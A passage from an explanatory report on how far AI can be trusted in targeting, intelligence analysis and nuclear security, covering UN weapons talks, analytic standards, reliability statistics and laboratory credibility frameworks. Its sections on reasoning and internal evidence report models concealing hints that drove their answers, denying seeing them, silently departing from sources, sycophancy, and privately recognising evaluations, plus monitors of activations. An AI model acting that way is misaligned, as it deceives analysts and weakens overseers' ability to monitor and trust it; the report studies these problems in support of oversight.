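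Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College raises a different objection to relying on tests. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts that reliability is a good standard for AI that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong. He thinks it is the wrong standard for plans and for predictions of what an enemy will do, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a coincidence in the data. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring closer, and mysteries, which do not.

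Maven's outputs involve both puzzles and mysteries. Whether an object is a missile launcher is a puzzle, but how much destroying it would weaken the enemy next week is closer to a mystery. The object's place in a target ranking that depends on that effect is also closer to a mystery.

Pfaff would judge the people and machines together by how well they "fit" their environment. He would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, and whether the team finds plausible explanations of events and revises them in response to feedback. A staff would repeat this assessment with each round of decisions. This approach is sensible for planning a campaign, where explanations can also help officers spot bad assumptions.

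Fit has no fixed threshold for success, though, and learning from feedback means making some mistakes first. Pfaff compares an army to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. Unlike a predator that misses its prey, an army that strikes the wrong building harms other people. For approving individual strikes, it makes more sense to keep strict standards for the parts someone can check, and to use fit only for judging the wider plan.

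### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. A group of government experts does most of the work, and explainability has appeared in some versions of its draft text but not others.

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped an earlier version's call for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use." It instead required that those responsible be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects, and it recommended realistic testing, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons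 systems* (2026) called for the deleted words to be restored, arguing that human control means little without them. By July 2026, the draft again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

States argued over the words "predictable," "explainable" and "traceable" at the group's last session, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico welcomed the words as a basis for human control and accountability. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately," because nobody had settled how predictable a weapon must be. The British delegate pointed out that the three words have no distinct legal meaning. She proposed dropping "traceable" and requiring that outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using the system. Wood could probably accept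 that, because it would cover engineers as well as operators.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told states that the safety measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He did not say, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, whether the report still included the word "explainable". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute.

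The full membership met in November to decide what to do with the report. A committee chair from Peru had proposed negotiating a treaty by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. On November 21 the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

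Even a binding agreement might not apply to Maven, or to Lavender as the officers described it. The December 2025 text covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator." An officer who approves each strike has intervened, and the text sets no minimum time for that decision.

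## AI that answers intelligence analysts' questions

US intelligence analysts already have to justify their conclusions in writing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, introduced common standards in 2007 and has revised them twice, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out what a report must contain.

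Analysts must describe their sources and anything that affects the sources' quality, such as age, bias or possible deception. They must state how likely an event is and explain why they are uncertain. Each term for likelihood has a fixed range, so "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions, explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong, and assess plausible alternatives.

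### Reasons and causes

An analyst can do nearly all of this without knowing how her own mind works. Suppose she writes that a foreign army will likely leave a border town, and her evidence is that empty trucks have arrived and the fuel depot has closed. Her reader can look at the photographs and ask whether an army might close a depot for some other reason. It makes no difference that a colleague's remark at lunch first made her suspect a withdrawal, because the directive requires her to give reasons that support the judgment, not to explain how she formed it.

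A language model could meet the same requirements by giving its sources, uncertainty and assumptions, along with alternatives to its answer, without anyone having to trace the answer through billions of parameters.

The requirement that judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy" differs from the others because it concerns what caused the judgment. Good written reasons can't show that an analyst obeyed it. An analyst who wants to please the White House can usually find respectable evidence for the conclusion it prefers. Agencies guard against this with training, reviews of finished reports, and an ombuds who hears complaints about political pressure. Language models have a similar fault, sycophancy, so it sometimes matters whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

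### A second delegation

In *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article published by the CIA, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. By that definition, an analyst who asks a language model a question is delegating part of the work again. The original delegation works partly because readers can question the analyst and her superiors know her record, and she needs some equivalent for the model.

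The CIA plans to delegate a lot of work to AI. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Government Executive, 2026) reported that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for analysts in April 2026. He said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

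Key judgments are a report's main conclusions, so drafting them is hard to separate from the analysis itself. An analyst who starts from a model's draft has to notice what is wrong with it, which is a different task from working out the answer. A model can also check a draft against some standards more easily than others. For example, it can check whether a draft gives a probability, but a draft that passes this check may still give the wrong one.

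Officials' statements about explainability are less specific. At a September 2025 conference, the CIA's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, described AI as an "intelligence amplifier" for a person who monitors everything happening. DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) summarized her panel as wanting explainability and transparency built in from the start. The article quotes only one panelist using the word "explainability", a Microsoft employee who didn't define it.

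Speed gets more emphasis. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The National Security Agency expects AI to do work that takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder for analysts to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If he is right, an agency could miss the problem even if it measured its output every month.

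The 2015 directive makes each agency head responsible for ensuring that the agency's reports meet the standards. It doesn't mention AI, and it contains no exception for reports drafted by software.

### Citations an analyst can open

A model can support an answer with links to documents, with a written chain of reasoning, or with evidence of its internal computation. Links come closest to what the directive already requires. Typically, a program searches a collection of reports, adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. The analyst can then check whether each report exists, whether it supports the claim, and how old it is, without knowing anything about neural networks. In the reliance experiments, people followed fewer wrong answers when a language model gave its sources.

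A citation doesn't establish where an answer came from. The model may have produced the answer from its training data and attached a document that happens to match it. The analyst can usually accept this, because the document supports the judgment either way.

Omissions are more dangerous because an analyst can open all five reports a model cites and still miss a sixth that contradicts them. The directive requires her to acknowledge significant contrary information, so she has to search for it herself, or at least have the model argue for the opposite conclusion.

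Whether she may cite the AI itself is a separate question, which the podcast Intel at the Edge has discussed. Under the directive, analysts consider what access a source had to the events. A language model had none, so it would be a strange source to cite, much as a library would be.

Software can also improve traceability. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that an analyst's most important steps, such as the alternatives and biases she considered, usually don't reach the reader. It proposes that AI tools record every step in a log that others can search and audit. The record of searches and retrieved documents would be dependable, because ordinary software can log these exactly. But if the log also includes the model's reasons for setting a document aside, the auditor has only the model's own account of those reasons.

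### The written chain of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps reflect how the model reached its answer, researchers ask a question normally, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

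In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned hints that biased the models' answers. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct answer to every example question was "A". Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, these hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

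*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) repeated the test on newer models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using one.

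These results raise a problem for the rule against policy preference. An analyst who tells a model what her boss believes is giving it a hint, and the boss's view may then appear in the model's reasoning as a conclusion from the evidence.

Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. This is fair, since leaving out one influence is different from inventing another. An analyst can report truthfully how the trucks influenced her judgment without mentioning that a remark at lunch did too. But if the hint alone changed the model's answer, the reasoning left out the influence that mattered most.

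Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads and could invent any explanation of how they did it, but they need paper for 4,817 times 368, and the paper shows their real working. Comparing forty reports on an army's movements may also require written working. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites research from 2026 in which models often kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests, as its title indicates, that even the placement of a hint affects faithfulness, so a single percentage describes any model poorly.

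*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the experiment closest to an analyst's work, tested whether models stick to a source they have been given and classified the reasoning they wrote. On "opposing" sources, which included material the models treated as misinformation, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains argued against the source before an output that departed from it. On social and safety topics the figure was 96.7%. GPT-4o's most common failure was to write about the document's structure, then depart from its content without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its chains classed as faithful.

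Intelligence analysts read propaganda as part of their job. If a minister lies in a speech, the analyst needs a summary that reports the lie accurately. If Claude tidies up the lie and explains why it departed from the source, its written reasoning may be perfectly honest, but the summary doesn't answer the analyst's question. The analyst could catch the problem because she knows what she asked for, but a supervisor who sees only the reasoning would probably think it looked responsible. If Claude departed from the source without saying so, neither of them would find out without opening the speech.

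Those models are now old, and newer ones may reveal less of their reasoning in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write faithful reasoning mainly when they need to write it out to solve a problem, then more capable models will need to do so for fewer of an analyst's questions.

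### Evidence from inside the model

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something about the model's behavior from them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied afterward did better. The activations therefore held information about the hint's influence that the second model couldn't get from the text. But a probe predicts only what it was trained to predict, so an agency would have to know in advance which influences to look for.

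*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

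The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the pair could in principle put false statements into a description if those statements helped with the rebuilding. But the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with other methods.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a good test score is weaker evidence of how it will behave on a real question.

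Developers can't yet fully explain a large model's answers. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, which had proved difficult. Translating models' internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

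An agency that required a complete account of every answer therefore couldn't buy any large language model. It could ask for something narrower, such as a monitor that warns the analyst when a model seems to be following her opinion. The monitor would need access to the model's activations, which a vendor may not give. It also wouldn't help with mistakes that have other causes. If a model's information about a foreign army is two years out of date, its activations may show nothing unusual.

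### Guessing

The answers themselves are easier to test. The independent firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

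The rate alone doesn't tell an analyst how many of the answers on her screen are wrong, because that also depends on how much the model knows. If *c* is the share of questions it answers correctly and *g* is its guessing rate, the share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − *c*)*g* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*g*).

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that every model answers 60% of the questions correctly.

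| Model | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are wrong, if *c* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra would have to answer about 96% of the questions correctly to match the reliability of Gemini 4 Argon in this example. The comparison is rough because the firm didn't run all the models at the same effort setting. An agency's model would also often work from documents, so it should have less need to guess.

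When a model can't answer a question of fact, such as the name of a general's deputy, it should decline. But it shouldn't decline most of the questions policymakers ask, such as whether a government will fall by spring. Nobody knows the answer to that, but the directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they should give the reader a probability.

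A model that gives probabilities should be tested for calibration, and testers can use the directive's vocabulary to do it. If a model marks 200 forecasts "likely," between 110 and 160 of them should come true. Testers who can't wait years for the results could use old questions, but the model's training data may include the outcomes.

### Asking again

Consistency is also part of answer quality. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if a model got it right across repeated tries and close variants.

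The drop between the two scores means that the models sometimes got a question right and sometimes got it, or a close variant, wrong. If each model had always failed the same few questions and their variants, the two scores would have been the same. Five independent tries at 97% accuracy would produce a similar drop, since 0.97⁵ is about 0.86.

The sample is skewed toward hard questions because the researchers built them from ones that some model had already failed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. These errors matter more to analysts who work with satellite photographs than to those who read newspapers.

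Inconsistency is a particular problem under the directive because analysts must explain why a judgment has changed. A good explanation would be a new report or a flaw in the earlier argument. If a model answers "likely" on Monday and "unlikely" on Thursday from the same documents, the analyst has no such explanation to give, although the model could invent one.

An analyst can use this weakness to check the model's answers by asking the same question twice in different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

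Outsiders can't see whether an agency tests models on its own questions. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation focused on Britain, found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that governments exempt them from many of the rules. Some secrecy is unavoidable because an enemy could use a list of the questions a model fails. But secrecy also prevents people affected by AI-assisted reports from knowing how often such reports are wrong.

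### Two answers on one analyst's desk

Suppose an analyst tells a model that she thinks a missile battery has left its base, and asks whether it has. The model answers that it very likely has, and cites a satellite photograph of empty shelters. The battery has left, but the photograph shows a different base, and the model agreed with her mainly because she had said what she thought.

She then asks whether a chemical plant makes rocket fuel. The model answers that this is very unlikely and cites sales records, rail traffic and an inspection report, all of which describe a fertilizer plant. The documents are genuine, but the owner converted the plant last year.

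| What she does | Battery: right answer, false reasons | Plant: wrong answer, plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning | It seems sound and doesn't mention her opinion | It seems sound |
| Opens the citations | The photograph shows another base | Every document supports the answer |
| Asks again without giving her opinion | The answer may change | The answer probably stays the same |
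| Consults a monitor of internal activity | It might show that the model was following her opinion | It probably shows nothing unusual |
| Checks the dates | The photograph is recent | The newest document is 14 months old |

If the analyst only opens the citations, she will doubt the right answer about the battery and believe the wrong one about the plant. She is still correct to doubt the battery answer, because the model's answer might well have matched hers even if the battery had not moved, and she could not have defended the judgment to a reader. Because the citation is bad, she knows to find a photograph of the right base, which will settle the question. For the plant, as with an outdated target record, the dates help her more than a better explanation would.

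Checking citations makes the answers an analyst accepts more accurate only if wrong answers have bad citations more often than right ones do. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the citations hold up for 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 80 answers pass the check, and 72 of those, or 90%, are right. The analyst sets aside the other 20 for more work, although 8 of them are right. If the citations held up equally often for right and wrong answers, the check would take just as long and accuracy would stay at 80%. An agency could find out whether the check helps by having staff open the citations for a few hundred answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

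## Nuclear security work, where test data are scarce

An intelligence agency can usually find a few hundred old questions with known answers. People who look for secret nuclear tests often can't, and neither can engineers who judge whether an aging part of a nuclear weapon still works, because the events they care about are rare or have never happened. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear weapons and helps detect other countries' weapons work. It has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State and Sandia National Laboratories, based in New Mexico, to study how far anyone can rely on AI for such questions.

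### How soon testing runs out

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The same rule gave the earlier figure of 3,000 trials for wrongful attacks, and the number of trials needed grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
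|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If one trial fails, showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

Countries have carried out just over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. A system that had detected every one of them might still miss one test in 700. Most of those tests were also very different from the tiny explosions inside steel vessels that some governments now suspect each other of hiding. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) stresses that a reliability claim is valid only for stated conditions of use, and that the evidence for it can expire when those conditions or the system change.

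False alarms are much easier to measure than misses because data from days without a threat are plentiful. A detector that takes a reading every minute produces more than 500,000 a year. If none of them causes a false alarm, the false alarm rate is probably below one in 175,000, though that limit is somewhat higher in practice because consecutive readings are similar. A developer can therefore have strong evidence about false alarms and almost none about misses, a difference that can't be seen in a single accuracy figure.

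Medical researchers use the same 3/*n* rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. For secret nuclear tests, the search may not have been thorough. Nobody reports a test that a system missed, so a record with no known failures may still include missed tests.

### Pacific Northwest's argument for knowing why

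According to PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), in national security "it's not good enough to know that a system works," and scientists also need to know how and why. The article publicizes the laboratory's own research, but Mark Greaves, a scientist there, gives a good reason for this requirement. Data on countries building nuclear weapons are sparse and a wrong guess could be disastrous, whereas Amazon has huge amounts of data for deciding who wants a lawn mower, and a wrong guess does little harm. Greaves wants explanations so that experts can check a system's conclusions and use their own knowledge to correct for gaps in its training.

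PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) describes Emily Mace, who searches thousands of signals for the few that might indicate nuclear activity. She uses features such as a pulse's shape, timing and duration to tell an unknown radioactive source from radon, cosmic rays or electrical noise. If an explanation showed that a network had flagged a signal because of its pulse shape, she could judge whether that shape meant anything, and if it showed that the network had responded to the hum of a nearby machine, she could discard the alarm.

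Greaves also says that a system may have been right 99 times out of 100 without anyone being able to explain why. With one error in 100 trials, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%. The larger problem is that all 100 cases may have shared a feature that the next one lacks.

Tom Grimes, another PNNL scientist, ran into this problem with background signals. A network often learns to recognize a source in a way that works only against the background in its training data, much like the network that recognized wolves by the snow. PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in National Security* (2021) describes how his team tried to prevent this. They used a network to determine how someone was using an instrument in an isolated setting, in a laboratory one door away and in an adjacent building, while the background kept changing. The researchers used the timing and consistency of patterns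 over a week of experiments to separate those that came from the instrument alone from those that also reflected the background. They then trained the network to ignore the mixed patterns.

The network did worse on the training data but better on real data, where it made about 25% fewer errors than a conventional system over multiple runs. PNNL doesn't give the error rates, so the improvement could be from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%. Still, a manager choosing between the two networks by their training scores would have picked the one that did worse on real data.

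This is good evidence that understanding a network can improve its answers. But the team could confirm the gain only by carrying an instrument to another room and checking, which nobody can do with a foreign nuclear test.

### The parts of Sandia's credibility case

Sandia's engineers face a similar shortage. In *Sandia’s Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, Feddema (2021) writes that there is very little data for detecting counterfeit and aging parts. On recognizing military targets, he adds that an adversary saves some capabilities and tactics for war. The test set for that task therefore lacks the most important examples.

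The laboratory's approach builds on the Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007, which its engineers already used for physics simulations. Engineers gather evidence under several headings and rate each from level 0 to level 3. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that these ratings quickly show where a simulation is strong or weak. The level required depends on the decision. Under the uncertainty heading, a rough early study can rely on judgment alone, which is level 0. Certifying a weapon component mainly from a simulation requires level 3, which includes a comprehensive uncertainty analysis and independent peer review.

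*Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) adapts the headings to machine learning, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* rewords them as plain questions. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) describes one of Sandia's test cases, a model that predicts a device's health from the waveform it produces in a non-destructive test. The faults in the last column are invented.

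| Part of the case | What engineers ask | A fault it could reveal in the device model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Do the data represent the devices the model will judge? | Every failed device came from one factory |
| Domain knowledge | Does the model respect the known physics? | It predicts that worn parts recover with age |
| Verification | Is the software correct? | A script swapped two labels |
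| Validation | Do predictions match experimental data held back from training? | It misses cracks that engineers find by opening the device |
| Uncertainty | Which errors could more data or a better model remove? | It is equally sure about common and rare designs |
| Explanation | Can the people who use the results learn the reasons for them? | It responds to noise from the test equipment |

Acquesta finds that validation and uncertainty estimates carry over to machine learning most easily. Verification is harder because, for a physics simulation, it means checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, and a machine learning model doesn't start with equations. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, but training can still settle on a mediocre approximation.

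Uncertainty has two parts. Measurement noise remains no matter how many devices engineers test, but ignorance from having tested only twelve devices shrinks as they test more. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project on monitoring the nuclear stockpile in which researchers separated the two so they could spend money on the part that more work can reduce. However, Acquesta notes that uncertainty estimates don't show whether a model is solving the right problem or whether its code has bugs.

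Extrapolation, or using a model outside the range of its training data, is especially dangerous, and Sandia often has to do it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) lists it among the main sources of error and warns that uses of machine learning in nuclear engineering have often outpaced formal understanding of the methods. Ray, Barone and colleagues report in *Verification of Data-Driven Models of Physical Phenomena using Interpretable Approximation* that neural networks used to approximate fine-scale physics tend to fail unpredictably, and that engineers therefore keep them out of mission-critical simulations.

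For materials such as polymer foams and 3D-printed metals, Oldfield describes a compromise in which engineers keep the traditional physics model and train a network only to correct its errors. The combination needs less data than a network alone and still obeys physical constraints. Part of the system is also understandable by design, so nobody has to work out afterward how that part operates.

### Trust is about the person

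Acquesta distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which people often confuse. Trust is a state of the decision maker, shown by whether she uses a model's output, while trustworthiness is a property of the model. Credibility, in Sandia's sense, is the technical evidence that supports trustworthiness, and a person can trust a model that lacks it. This evidence resembles the grounds for "justified confidence" that a national commission wanted from the Pentagon.

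In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, Stracuzzi and Speed (2020) write, "Trust is not the goal." They want better decisions, and they criticize the belief that analysts will use a tool well once developers make it more accurate or explain it. They also show how hard it is to tell whether someone's trust is appropriate. A doctor who departs from the statistically best diagnosis after a COVID-19 test may be trusting the test too much, may be misjudging symptoms, or may have seen unusual patients, and an observer usually can't tell which. In nuclear work, researchers may not know which diagnoses were wrong, so they can't measure how often operators accept errors.

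In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025), Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues at Sandia, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Virginia Tech turned the distinction into a scoring system. It rates an AI system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, always for a particular task. The performance score measures how well people know the system's performance, not how good it is, so a detector that careful testers had shown to miss 40% of targets could score a 4. Transparency has its own score, based on whether users understand how the system reaches its results and can predict what it will do.

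| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions | PhaseNet, finding earthquake waves in Italian data |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of performance | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

PhaseNet is a neural network that picks out seismic waves in ground sensor data. It finds about 80% of them, plus or minus five percentage points, and it gets a 3 because researchers measured this detection rate on the right kind of data. GPT-4 did well on general science tests, but nobody had systematically tested it on nuclear science. Steinmetz and colleagues knew of only one public set of nuclear questions, with 100 items. A model that answered all of them correctly could still have an error rate of 3%.

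GPT-4 is obsolete, but a much better model would also start with a 2 for performance until someone tested it on nuclear questions. GPT-4 got a 1 for transparency because outsiders had no access to its internal numbers, even though it could write an explanation whenever a user asked.

Steinmetz and colleagues leave it to people who know the task to judge how much transparency can make up for unknown performance, since this can't be determined from the scores. They also admit that some of their criteria are subjective. This judgment is hard to avoid for a system that looks for secret nuclear tests, because its ability to detect real ones may stay unknown for years.

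### Simulated explosions

Physics simulations can supply some of the missing data. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate the energy released by very small nuclear tests from the debris left in the containment vessel. The models were trained on 66 million simulated cases, using the gamma rays that an inspector would measure outside the vessel. For tests measured a month to a year later, the estimates were off by 12.4% on average. When the models only had to decide whether a test exceeded the equivalent of one kilogram of TNT, they were right more than 95% of the time, even for explosions within 100 grams of that limit.

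The 66 million cases were simulated rather than tested under the conditions of use, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers assumed, for example, that the plutonium and its fission products spread over the vessel wall in the same way. If they don't, every case contains the error, and simulating more cases would not reveal it. Real debris from a few tests would be a better check.

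The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, is usually read as forbidding any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The gamma rays show how much energy a test released but do not directly show whether the reaction sustained itself. The model can therefore estimate the energy accurately without directly establishing whether the test was forbidden, and the researchers suggest that governments might consider a limit based on energy instead.

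Known physics can also be used to check a model's answer. *A Semi-Supervised Learning Method to Produce Explainable Radioisotope Proportion Estimates* (Van Omen and Morrow, 2024) describes a neural network built at Sandia for an inexpensive gamma-ray detector. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays in its own pattern of energies. The network estimates how much each isotope contributed to a measurement. Software then adds up the known patterns in those proportions and compares the result with what the detector recorded. If the two differ too much for a signal of that strength, an alarm warns the analyst that the measurement is unlike the training data.

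If the network was never trained on the pattern of cesium-137, it will misidentify a cesium source. No mixture of the isotopes it knows will fit the measured spectrum well, and the poor fit warns the analyst that the answer may be wrong. This comparison tests the answer without showing how the network reached it. It works poorly when the signal is weak, and a good fit does not prove the answer is right, because different mixtures can produce similar spectra.

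### What an explanation adds, and how to test it

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a way to calculate what knowledge of a system's workings is worth. Let *q* be the probability, based on examining the software, that it has no dangerous faults. Let *f* be the chance that it fails at each use if it does have one. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is

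*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The second part shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but *q* stays the same. If engineers are justifiably 90% sure that the software is free of faults, it has at least a 90% chance of getting through any number of uses without failing. Testing alone gives much weaker assurance, because a thousand clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of three in 1,000, and at that rate the software would almost certainly fail during its next 10,000 uses.

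A new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, while the fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues think aviation can manage with so few tests because certifiers examine the software closely, then need only enough evidence to cover the first months of a small fleet. Those flights provide evidence for the next stage. A detector of secret nuclear tests may run for years before its first real case, so it can't build up a record this way.

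The formula doesn't fit a neural network directly, because a network that reads noisy data will always make some mistakes. But it can apply to a specific fault, such as reliance on the background. If engineers can show that a network ignores the background, they have some reason to expect that results from one building will hold in another. Knowing the mechanism lets them extend test results to untested conditions, though the network will still make ordinary errors.

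The obvious objection is that the explanation may be wrong. Researchers have begun to apply LIME and similar methods to gamma-ray models (Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues, *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*), but these methods only approximate what a model does. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues accept this point in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* and want engineers to assess the credibility of the explanation too. They wouldn't ban black-box models but would ask for a reason to use one.

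The value of an explanation depends on how often the method would expose a bad network. Suppose half of all candidate networks are bad because they rely on the background, and an explanation method clears 90% of the good ones. If it also clears 60% of the bad ones, a cleared network has only a 60% chance of being good, up from 50% before the check. If it clears 5% of the bad ones, that chance rises to about 95%.

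Engineers can measure those rates without waiting for a nuclear explosion. They can train networks on data in which the background reveals the answer, then count how many the method wrongly approves. If it catches all of 60 such networks, it probably misses fewer than 5% of them by the 3/*n* rule. Testing 60 networks is far more manageable than running 30,000 trials, but it covers only the faults engineers have thought to plant.

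Pan and colleagues are stricter, at least for generative AI. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and a refusal to answer as a success if the system had too little evidence. The rule about reasoning would be needlessly strict for a system that had completed 30,000 trials without error, but it makes more sense where the reasoning is most of the evidence anyone has for judging an answer.

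### From a test vehicle to a warhead

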